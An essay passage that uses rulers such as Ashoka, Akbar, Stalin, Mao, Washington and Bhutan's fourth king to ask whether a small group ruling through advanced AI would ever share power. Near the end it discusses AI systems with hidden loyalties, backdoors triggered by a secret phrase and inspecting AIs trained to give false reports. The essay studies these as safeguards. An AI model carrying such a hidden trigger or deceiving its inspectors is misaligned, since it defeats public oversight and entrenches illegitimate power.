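Emperor Wu of the Han dynasty ruled China from 141 to 87 BCE and spent more than forty of those years at war, mostly against the Xiongnu, nomads to the north. In 89 BCE his ministers proposed settling soldiers at Luntai, an oasis far to the west. He refused and expressed regret for the suffering his campaigns had caused. According to *A Han Emperor Accepting the Blame*, many consider his reply the first edict in Chinese history in which an emperor accepted blame.

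He had many reasons to stop. The Xiongnu had destroyed one of his armies the year before, and its commander had surrendered. His son and heir had died in 91 BCE after false accusations of witchcraft drove him to revolt. According to FEE, a think tank that publishes popular commentary, taxes and spending had weakened the empire so much that he had to retreat.

Historians disagree about how much Wu changed. Xin Deyong argues that Sima Guang, a historian writing more than a thousand years later, invented Wu's repentance to suit his own politics. Li (2015), in *A discussion with Mr. Xin*, replies that much earlier texts record the emperor's remorse, his efforts to help farmers and his decision to rest the army. But even if Li is right, Wu gave up a policy he could no longer afford. He left the state monopolies on salt and iron in place, and officials were still arguing about them six years after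 his death. He died two years after the edict, so we don't know whether he would have gone back to war once the treasury was full.

To his credit, Wu made a minor official chancellor after the man dared to write to him in defence of the dead prince.

The Mughal emperor Akbar, who ruled much of India from 1556 to 1605, is closer to a ruler who reflects with advisors. In 1568 he captured the fortress of Chittor, had some 30,000 people killed, and celebrated a victory over unbelievers. In 1575 he built a hall for religious debate. At first he invited only Sunni Muslims, but within a few years he was also listening to Shias, Hindus, Jains, Zoroastrians and Jesuit priests. He gave up much of orthodox Islam and adopted a policy of "peace with all", under which no subject should suffer for his religion. His friend and court historian Abu'l-Fazl reports him saying that he had once forced people to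 conform to his faith, and had grown ashamed of it as he learned more.

Akbar's tolerance was also politically useful. He needed Hindu princes as allies against his own unruly nobles, and he had begun to court them before the debates, and even before Chittor, by ending a tax on Hindu pilgrims. But he was more tolerant than an alliance required. He gained little from Jains or Jesuits, and his unorthodox views helped his enemies. When nobles in the east rebelled in 1580, partly over money, a Muslim judge declared the revolt lawful. Akbar put it down and remained tolerant for another twenty-five years.

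The evidence for this change is better than the evidence for Ashoka's, because it doesn't depend on admirers. Abd al-Qadir Badauni, a courtier horrified by Akbar's opinions, complained in a secret history of much the same change that Abu'l-Fazl praised. But Akbar's debates and reflection changed his views on religion but not his ambition to conquer his neighbours. He took Kashmir, Sind and part of the Deccan after adopting "peace with all", which meant peace among his subjects.

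### Four rulers who hardened

Alexander I of Russia, who ruled from 1801 to 1825, had a Swiss republican as his tutor. As a young man he told friends that he would like to give Russia a constitution and then retire. He granted Poland a constitution in 1815, and three years later he spoke of extending free institutions to the rest of his empire. Then revolutions broke out in Spain and Naples, and in October 1820 one of his favourite guards regiments mutinied. The soldiers were protesting against a brutal colonel, but Alexander insisted that revolutionaries were behind them. According to the Austrian minister Metternich, Alexander told him that autumn that he regretted everything he had said and done between 1814 and 1818.

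Metternich liked to take credit for converting people, so he isn't an ideal witness, but Alexander's conduct fits his account. Alexander shelved a draft constitution, banned secret societies and, until his death, kept the military colonies, where peasants lived under army discipline. But his goals may have changed less than his opinions. Even when he praised constitutions, he never let one limit his power in Russia. He seems to have wanted to be a generous ruler who gave his people freedom, and to have lost interest when they began to take it for themselves.

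Stalin's goals hardly changed. He joined the Bolsheviks as a young man and believed in class war all his life, and archives opened after the Soviet Union fell show that he talked about it in private much as he did in public. He did change tactics. In March 1930, when peasants were revolting against collective farms and the spring sowing was in danger, he blamed local officials for going too far and let peasants leave the farms. The share of households on collective farms fell from over half to about a quarter within months. He then resumed collectivization, and at least five million people died in the famine that followed.

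He also suppressed the results of the 1937 census and had the officials in charge arrested. The census had counted about 162 million people, millions fewer than he had led the country to expect, partly because of the famine. Victory in the Second World War left him safer than he had ever been, but he kept having colleagues shot and was preparing a new purge when he died.

Mao had an unusually good chance to correct himself. In 1958 he launched the Great Leap Forward, which forced peasants into communes and took their grain on the basis of greatly inflated harvest reports. By early 1959 he knew that something was wrong and had begun to slow the Leap down. That summer his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, who had seen hungry villages, described the problems to him in a private letter. Mao took the letter as an attack, circulated it at a meeting of party leaders, dismissed Peng and sped up the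 Leap again. The famine was deadliest the following year, in 1960. Estimates of the total deaths vary widely, but many are around 30 million.

Mao retreated from the Great Leap Forward in 1961, and the next year he accepted some of the blame in front of 7,000 officials. Within months he was demanding renewed class struggle, and in 1966 he began the Cultural Revolution, partly to get rid of the colleagues who had repaired the damage. Judged by how long it lasted, his apology was a change of tactics. Bad information, which the optimist blames for many deaths under dictators, explains why the famine started better than why it continued.

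Robert Mugabe treated his opponents in the 1980s much as he did from 2000, although different people could threaten him in each period. He is often described as a good leader who went bad. When he became prime minister of Zimbabwe in 1980, he promised reconciliation with the white minority, and his government built schools and clinics. But between 1983 and 1987 his soldiers killed thousands of people, perhaps as many as 20,000, mostly from the Ndebele minority, whom he suspected of supporting a rival. Church and legal organisations published survivors' testimony in 1997. He started backing violent seizures of white-owned farms only in 2000, after losing a referendum on a new constitution.

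Nearly all these rulers heard from somebody who disagreed with them:

| Ruler | Someone who contradicted him | What the ruler did | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashoka | Unknown, though he ordered officials to report disputes in his council | Unknown | His own inscriptions |
| Emperor Wu | Sima Qian, who defended a defeated general | Had him castrated | Histories by officials of his dynasty |
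| Akbar | Senior Sunni scholars | Sent two of them away to Mecca | A court history, a critic's secret history, Jesuit letters |
| Alexander I | Nikolai Karamzin, who urged him in 1811 not to limit his own power | Received him coldly, then made him a friend | Letters, memoirs and draft laws |
| Stalin | Nikolai Bukharin, who opposed forcing peasants onto collective farms | Removed him from the leadership in 1929 and had him shot in 1938 | Party and police archives |
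| Mao | Peng Dehuai | Dismissed him | Party documents and participants' notes, with many archives still closed |
| Mugabe | Edgar Tekere, a party founder who attacked corruption and plans for a one-party state | Expelled him from the party in 1988 | Survivors' testimony, court cases, election results |

Mao could not have frightened a candid AI advisor as he frightened Peng's colleagues, but he could have ordered it to stop arguing.

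Seven famous cases can't show how often rulers improve. People remember Ashoka because his story is so unusual, and other kings may have grown kinder without leaving inscriptions about it. Flattering courtiers make good changes look larger than they were. Cruelty leaves survivors and mass graves as evidence, but a victorious tyrant can burn the records.

### Years in office and personal rule

Political scientists have tried to avoid these problems by studying many rulers. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz scored dictators for each year from 1946 to 2010 on eight signs of personal control, such as whether the ruler commands the security services himself, has created his own armed guard or can ignore his party's leadership. They combined the scores into an index from 0 to 1.

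Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's *Personalism in Dictatorships* uses these scores to follow 466 dictators over time. On average, personal control rises quickly in a ruler's early years and more slowly after about twenty years. Some of this rise may occur because rulers with more personal control last longer. The average dictator lasted 8.8 years, so the figures for later years come from an unusual minority. For example, if half of all dictators scored 0.6 and lasted twenty years, while the other half scored 0.2 and lasted five, the average score would rise from 0.4 to 0.6 after the fifth year even though no dictator had changed.

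The index measures control, and a ruler who always wanted total control may need years to get it. Of the 166 dictators who gave posts to loyalists as a first step towards controlling civilian institutions, 83% did so in their first year. Another 93 never took any of the eight steps, and apart from the two who lasted longest, they stayed in power for an average of only 2.7 years. Some probably fell because they had not protected themselves, and others fell before they had the chance. Neither pattern suggests that decades of power usually made modest men power-hungry.

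Economies also do worse the longer a ruler stays. Papaioannou and van Zanden (2012), in *The Dictator Effect*, studied 58 countries in Africa and the Near East from 1960 to 2009. They estimated that each additional year under the same ruler lowered annual growth in income per person by 0.13 percentage points. After twenty years the loss is 2.6 points a year, more than the sample's average growth of 1.6%. Inflation also rose. On a scale of political institutions from −10 (very autocratic) to 10 (very democratic), a country lost about one point after 20 to 25 years under the same ruler. The loss of growth was smaller when they added Latin America, and mostly disappeared in countries with a long history as states.

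None of these figures measures what rulers wanted. In the 2012 paper, Papaioannou and van Zanden suggested that ageing dictators plunder more because they have less time left, or that frightened subordinates stop telling them the truth. The journal version, *The dictator effect* (2014), kept the problem of bad information but also blamed the "winner effect", a change in the dictator's personality. Any of these causes would slow growth, so slower growth can't show which was at work.

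Mugabe's record shows that economic growth can be a poor measure of a ruler's character. Papaioannou and van Zanden plot the records of four dictators, including Mugabe, whose economies mostly did well at first and then collapsed. The massacres of the Ndebele happened in the earlier, more prosperous years. Easterly and Pennings warn more generally in *Shrinking dictators* that average growth during a leader's time in office reveals very little about what that leader contributed.

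The lack of constraints may matter more than the length of rule. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compared countries from 1961 to 2010 and found that the economies of autocracies where one person or a small elite held power grew by an average of 1.37% a year. Autocracies with strong parties or other institutions grew by 2.31%, almost as fast as democracies at 2.4%. Low private investment, poor public services and conflict seem to explain the gap. These are reasons to avoid small ruling groups today, but a ruler with advanced AI would not need private investors.

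*Income, Democracy, and the Cunning of Reason* (Treisman 2012) comes closest to measuring a change in rulers themselves. Countries that grow richer usually become more democratic only after the current leader leaves, and Treisman gives evidence that leaders become more conservative the longer they stay. Their outlook may really change, but a ruler who has been in office for twenty years also has more enemies and more crimes to answer for, so he has more to fear from reform even if his values haven't changed.

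### What past rulers lacked and what they feared

Much of what went wrong for these rulers would not affect a ruling group. Democracy Digest's *The new dictators* reports that dictators promote incompetent loyalists because they fear able rivals. Dictators also grow old and suspicious, as Stalin did, and may start to plunder when they have only a few years left.

A long life helps less than it seems to, though. The economist Mancur Olson argued that a ruler who expects to rule for long takes care of his subjects because he lives off what they produce. That reasoning fails if machines produce everything. Oil states are probably the closest comparison, since their rulers can live off oil instead of their subjects' work. Papaioannou and van Zanden found no clear effect of long rule on growth in those countries, but political institutions still got worse. If a ruling group follows the same pattern,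 its subjects could stay rich while losing whatever say they had.

Past rulers also changed under pressures that a secure ruler would not face. Wu had lost an army and a son, and he knew he was dying. Akbar needed Hindu allies. Stalin let peasants leave the collective farms in 1930 because he feared losing the harvest, and Mao ended the Great Leap because the economy was collapsing. Stalin's and Mao's retreats were only tactical, but they saved lives, and a ruler who needed nothing from his subjects would have had no reason to make them. Death eventually removed the rulers who refused to change. If rulers did not age, Stalin would still be in power, although Ashoka could have kept his promise himself instead of leaving it to his descendants.

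Ashoka's remorse depended less on weakness than the other rulers' changes did, but it still depended on the harm he had done. The people of Kalinga could fight back, so he had to kill a great many of them to win. A ruler with overwhelming AI systems might take over a country without a battle. He would do much less harm at the time, but he might never see anything that made him doubt his right to rule it.

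## Giving up power voluntarily

Ashoka regretted conquering Kalinga but kept it. A ruler with stronger doubts could hand some or all of his power to other people. He would only have to conclude that other people, deciding together, were more likely than he was to find the best future, without working out what it looks like himself. That is easier than reaching correct views about digital minds or population, and it could do as much good, because a large society is more likely than a group of five to include people who aim at the good.

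### The argument from self-doubt

Suppose a ruler can share power, which guarantees a future worth 80, or keep it, which leads to a future worth 100 if his values are good and 10 if they aren't. If the chance that his values are good is *p*, keeping power has an expected value of 10 + 90*p*. The two options are equal when *p* is about 78%. If he is 70% confident in his values, keeping power is worth 73 and he should share it, but at 80% keeping it is worth 82 and he should keep it.

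The break-even point depends on the numbers, which are only illustrative. If sharing power were worth 60, the ruler should share it only if his confidence was below 56%. If a future shaped by bad values were worth −100, he would need to be more than 90% confident for keeping power to make sense.

Overconfidence can therefore lead rulers to keep power when sharing it would be better. Suppose rulers who feel 90% sure of their values are right only 60% of the time. Each expects 91 from keeping power and keeps it, but the average result is 64, which is 16 less than sharing would have given. Underconfidence can lead to the opposite mistake. Rulers who had a 90% chance of being right, but put it at 70%, would share power, and the result would be 11 lower on average than if they had kept it.

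An AI advisor could tell the ruler how often people as sure as he is have been wrong. If ten rulers with ten incompatible creeds are each 90% sure, at most one is right. The church ruler might readily accept that the other nine are wrong without doubting his own creed.

Many rulers would never make this calculation, because they value power for its own sake. If a ruler is 70% confident that his values are good, sharing power is better by only 7 points, so he will keep power if he counts holding it as worth 8 points. If he counts it as worth more than 70, he will keep it even if he is certain that his values are bad, so he has no reason to ask how good they are.

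The argument also assumes that the nationalist wants whatever is best. If he instead judges every future by how well it serves his nationalism, sharing power can only make the future worse by that standard, and doubts about whether nationalism is right don't change his judgment.

A ruler who doubts his values could object that he should investigate before giving up any power. If an AI could tell him for certain whether his values were good, he could keep power if they were and share it if they weren't. If he is 70% confident that they are good, this plan is worth 94, compared with 80 for sharing at once. But he might keep power even after learning that his values were bad. If *h* is the chance that he would share it, waiting is worth 73 + 21*h*, which is more than 80 only if *h* is above one third. It may well be lower, because he controls the test, can repeat it and has no deadline.

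### Rulers who stepped down

The Roman general Sulla won a civil war in 82 BCE, became dictator with no time limit, and published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. Within about three years he gave up the office and retired to the country. He seems to have sincerely believed that the Senate should govern Rome, since he had rewritten the laws to strengthen it. But he gave up power after using it to get what he wanted. By then he had also killed many of the people who might have taken revenge, and had settled tens of thousands of loyal veterans around Italy. Within ten years of his death, two of his former commanders had undone much of his constitution.

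Illness played a large part in two other abdications. The emperor Diocletian retired in 305 after twenty years in power and a serious illness. Charles V, who ruled Spain, the Netherlands and the Holy Roman Empire, had severe gout and had failed to defeat the German Protestants when he began giving up his thrones in 1555. Diocletian seems to have been glad to go. According to a later Roman writer, when former colleagues asked him to return, he told them they wouldn't ask if they could see the cabbages he had planted. But neither man gave his subjects any say. Diocletian left the empire to other emperors, who were soon fighting one another, and Charles left his lands to his son and his brother.

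George Washington gave up command of the American army in 1783, after some of his unpaid officers had come close to defying Congress. In 1797 he left the presidency, although he could probably have won a third term. He believed in republican government, wanted to go home, and cared greatly about his reputation, which retirement improved. But he had never held absolute power over the country, and Congress and thirteen states would probably have resisted a king. The law did give him nearly complete power over the people he enslaved, and he kept that power all his life, arranging for their freedom only in his will.

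Jigme Singye Wangchuck, the fourth king of Bhutan, came closer to acting on self-doubt. No revolt or foreign army forced him to give up power. In 1998 he stopped running the government himself and gave the National Assembly the power to remove a king by a two-thirds vote. He then ordered a written constitution, although many of his subjects begged him to stay in charge. He abdicated in 2006, aged 51, and his son presided over the first parliamentary elections in 2008.

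King Jigme Singye Wangchuck of Bhutan argued that birth is a poor way to choose a ruler, because a bad king might inherit the throne. This was a doubt about his heirs more than about himself. He had also seen other Himalayan monarchies fail: India had absorbed Sikkim in 1975, and Nepal's king was losing his throne. His government had decided who counted as a citizen before it held elections, and the voters of 2008 did not include most of the roughly 100,000 Nepali-speaking people who had fled Bhutan or been driven out under his rule in the early 1990s.

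King George Tupou V of Tonga announced in 2008 that he would give up most of his powers. He said he favoured reform, but campaigners had demanded it since the 1980s, and in 2006 rioters had burned much of the capital's business district. In 2010, ordinary voters chose a majority of parliament for the first time, 17 of the 26 members. Nobles kept the other nine seats, and the king kept a veto and the power to dissolve parliament. His brother and successor dissolved it in 2017.

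Chiang Ching-kuo, the president of Taiwan, who had once run its secret police, tolerated a new and illegal opposition party in 1986 and ended 38 years of martial law in 1987. He was very ill with diabetes and died six months later. Inside Story mentions rising demands for reform and a growing Taiwanese nationalist opposition among the pressures on his party, the Kuomintang. But he had good reason to expect the party to stay in office. It had won over 70% of the vote in every previous election, according to *Faction versus Ideology* (2009), and it still won 59% in 1989. The Christian Science Monitor's *Taiwan Voters Opt for Stability* reports that after the December 1991 election it held more than three quarters of the National Assembly, enough to amend the constitution without the opposition. It did not lose the presidency until 2000.

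### Conceding from strength

The political scientists Slater and Wong (2012) call Chiang's strategy "conceding-to-thrive". A ruling party can hold free elections without losing them. They think a party is most likely to hold them when it expects a solid win, when a shock shows that it is past its peak, and when its leader judges that reform will keep it in power longer. The shock could be a bad election result, an economic crisis, mass protests or a foreign patron's threat to withdraw support. A party that waits too long may lose badly and face revenge, so the best time to concede is soon after the peak.

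*The Strength to Concede* (Slater and Wong, 2013) applies this to ruling parties that conceded in Taiwan, South Korea and Indonesia, and to parties in Singapore, Malaysia and China that were well placed to concede but had not. Slater and Wong's later book, *From Development to Democracy*, covers twelve Asian cases in which economic success should have made rulers confident of winning elections. Three became consolidated democracies, three began democratic reforms that remained incomplete or failed, and six avoided democratization.

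South Korea fits the theory less neatly than Taiwan, because fear of unrest explains Roh Tae-woo's concession at least as well as confidence does. Roh accepted direct presidential elections in June 1987, after weeks of nationwide protests. The Los Angeles Times' *Roh Wins S. Korea Presidential Vote* reports that he won that December with 36.6% of the vote, helped by a split between his two main opponents.

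### How often rulers meant to share power

*Democracy by mistake* (Treisman 2020) examined 270 episodes of democratization since 1800, using eight definitions of the term. The episodes listed in its online appendix include Bhutan, Tonga and Taiwan. On average across the definitions, rulers chose reform deliberately in 23% of cases, could not have prevented democratization in 3%, and helped cause it by mistake in 74% (67% to 85%, depending on the definition).

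Treisman counts a choice as a mistake if it gave the ruler less chance of getting what he wanted, usually to stay in power, than another choice open to him. For example, Augusto Pinochet was sure he would win Chile's 1988 plebiscite, and Argentina's General Galtieri was sure Britain would not fight for the Falklands.

Treisman's judgements about which cases resulted from mistakes depend on what would have happened otherwise, and mistakes are easier to see once a regime has fallen. A research assistant reclassified 14 of the cases and agreed about all 12 that Treisman had attributed to mistakes, but used the same sources.

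Even the 23% probably overstates how often rulers acted from conviction. Treisman counted a case as deliberate if the ruler was still in office when the reforms began and had made no clear mistake. About a third of the deliberate cases fitted at least one of five theories he tested in which rulers share power for a practical purpose, such as preventing a revolution or winning votes from a rival faction. The rest had other causes, including foreign occupation and international pressure. In Asterisk's *Democracy by Mistake*, Treisman describes F. W. de Klerk's decision to end apartheid in South Africa as deliberate, but says fear of unrest was a powerful motive.

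A ruler who steps aside to avoid bloodshed also counts as choosing deliberately, so the 23% may include some acts of conscience. Treisman studied only countries that became more democratic, so the figures leave out rulers who considered sharing power and decided against it. They therefore can't show what proportion of all rulers share power voluntarily.

In 7% to 12% of cases, the mistake was to promote someone who later dismantled the regime or defended it badly. For example, Franco chose Juan Carlos as his successor in Spain, and Suharto chose B. J. Habibie in Indonesia. Slater and Wong count Habibie as a leader who conceded from a position of strength. Both descriptions can be right, because Suharto made the mistake of promoting Habibie, who then chose to hold free elections.

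### Which motives would survive

A ruling group with AI advisors would make far fewer mistakes of this kind. Even an obedient advisor would have told Pinochet that he was going to lose, if he had asked. If so, the most common route from dictatorship to democracy would mostly close, and people would depend on the rulers' deliberate choices. Most of the past motives for sharing power would also disappear if rulers didn't age and nobody could overthrow them:

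| Motive | Example | Would it move a secure ruler who doesn't age? |
|---|---|---|
| Illness or old age | Diocletian, Charles V | No |
| Fear of unrest | George Tupou V, de Klerk | No |
| Doubt about heirs | Fourth king of Bhutan | Only if he planned to appoint successors |
| Confidence of winning elections | Chiang Ching-kuo | Only if he had some other reason to hold them |
| Wish for admiration | Washington | Possibly |
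| Belief that others should govern | Washington, Sulla | Yes |

The table omits secured privileges because they make leaving easier but don't give a ruler a reason to leave. AI could guarantee a former ruler a very comfortable life, but he would be just as comfortable if he stayed.

Democracy Paradox's *Democratization Through Strength* (2022) quotes Michael Miller, who argues that democratization is most likely when it shifts power least, either because rulers are already weak or because they expect to stay strong. A small ruling group would face almost the largest possible shift by giving up power. Its power also would not be declining, so it would not experience the kind of shock that Slater and Wong think persuades strong parties to concede.

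Growing wealth usually leads to democracy only after the current leader leaves, and these rulers might never leave. In a review of research, Treisman (2020) adds economic crises and military defeats as possible triggers, but a ruling group might never experience those either. Treisman also finds that reforming autocrats tend either to democratize or to lose power fairly quickly, which helps explain why long-serving autocrats are rarely reformers. A reformer who could not lose power would have time to finish his reforms. But autocrats tend to attempt less reform after their first year in office, so subjects should not assume that a ruler who delays reform will eventually carry it out.

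The wish for admiration could lead a ruler to give up power, since people admired George Washington for leaving office. But a ruler would not need to leave if his AI could make people admire him anyway.

In a ruling group of five, self-doubt could make matters worse, because the member with the most doubts is the most likely to resign and leave his share of power to the other four. He would do better to stay and vote to share power, or to give his share to people outside the group if the other four allow it.

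### Making a handover credible

When past rulers stepped down, soldiers and officials began taking orders from someone else. AI systems designed to obey a particular ruler would keep obeying him after he stepped down unless someone changed them, and until then others could govern only with his permission.

Under a *revocable grant*, a ruler gives up some power but can take it back. He might let an elected parliament make laws while he keeps command of the AI systems. The Ottoman sultan Abdülhamid II accepted a constitution and a parliament in 1876, but soon dissolved the parliament and suspended the constitution. If a ruler has a 2% chance of revoking such a grant each year, it has a 36% chance of lasting fifty years and a 13% chance of lasting a century. A ruler who never ages can always change his mind, whereas a mortal king's grant can outlive him. Still, a revocable grant lets the ruler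 see how other people govern before he gives up more power.

*Binding limits* leave him in charge but stop him from doing certain things, such as cancelling elections or imprisoning people without trial. AI systems could make such limits much firmer than a written constitution, but only if they refused orders to break the limits, remove them, or build other AI systems without them. Outsiders would also need to inspect the systems repeatedly for hidden loyalties. Limits this firm could create a lock-in of their own, so someone other than the ruler, perhaps a large majority of the public, should be able to change them.

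Under *power-sharing*, the AI systems act only if several people or institutions agree. If any four of seven keyholders can authorise an order, for example, the former ruler could hold one key without being able to act alone. The arrangement is credible only if he controls fewer than three of the other keyholders and no other powerful AI systems obey him.

*Full abdication* means that the ruler gives up every key, and the hard part is proving that he has. He might have hidden a copy of an obedient AI system, or trained the new systems to obey him when he uses a secret phrase. His successors could retrain the systems and control the computer chips that a hidden copy would need. But they would probably need AI to inspect the systems, and if the former ruler had trained the inspecting AI, he could have trained it to give false reports. So he would have to let other people develop their own inspection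 systems while he was still in power, which would be a good early sign that he meant to leave.

### What a ruler could fairly fear

A ruler also can't undo a credible handover if it goes badly, so he could reasonably fear punishment, even if he deserved it. The Los Angeles Times (May 1988) reported that South Korea's new National Assembly had the power to investigate the former ruler Chun Doo-hwan and the army's suppression of the Kwangju uprising, in which at least 194 people died. A court sentenced Chun to death in 1996, though he was later pardoned. Pinochet spent the years after his plebiscite defeat negotiating protections for the military.

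A ruler who doesn't age has even more to lose by giving up power, because a life sentence might never end. His subjects could promise him an amnesty and an AI guard that would protect him and his home but obey no other orders. His victims would have good reason to object, but the offer could still be worth making if he would otherwise stay in power forever.

He could also fear that his successors would govern worse, as Diocletian's did when they fought one another. A majority might vote to persecute a minority, or one faction might seize the AI systems and become a new ruling group. A well-meaning ruler could also share the optimist's worry about very many people having AI-built weapons. That is a good reason to transfer power to institutions that can control such weapons, instead of giving everyone a copy of the AI.

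If a badly planned handover were worth only 30 on the earlier scale, the ruler should give up power only if his confidence in his values was below 22%. But he has some control over how well the handover goes. He could let local councils govern first, train independent inspectors and test the new courts while he was still there to correct problems. If he had done none of this after a century, the risk of a bad handover would be partly his own fault.

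He might also fear that voters would reject policies he cared about. They almost certainly would reject some, but this alone is a poor reason to stay in power, because the case for sharing power began with the possibility that he was wrong about them.
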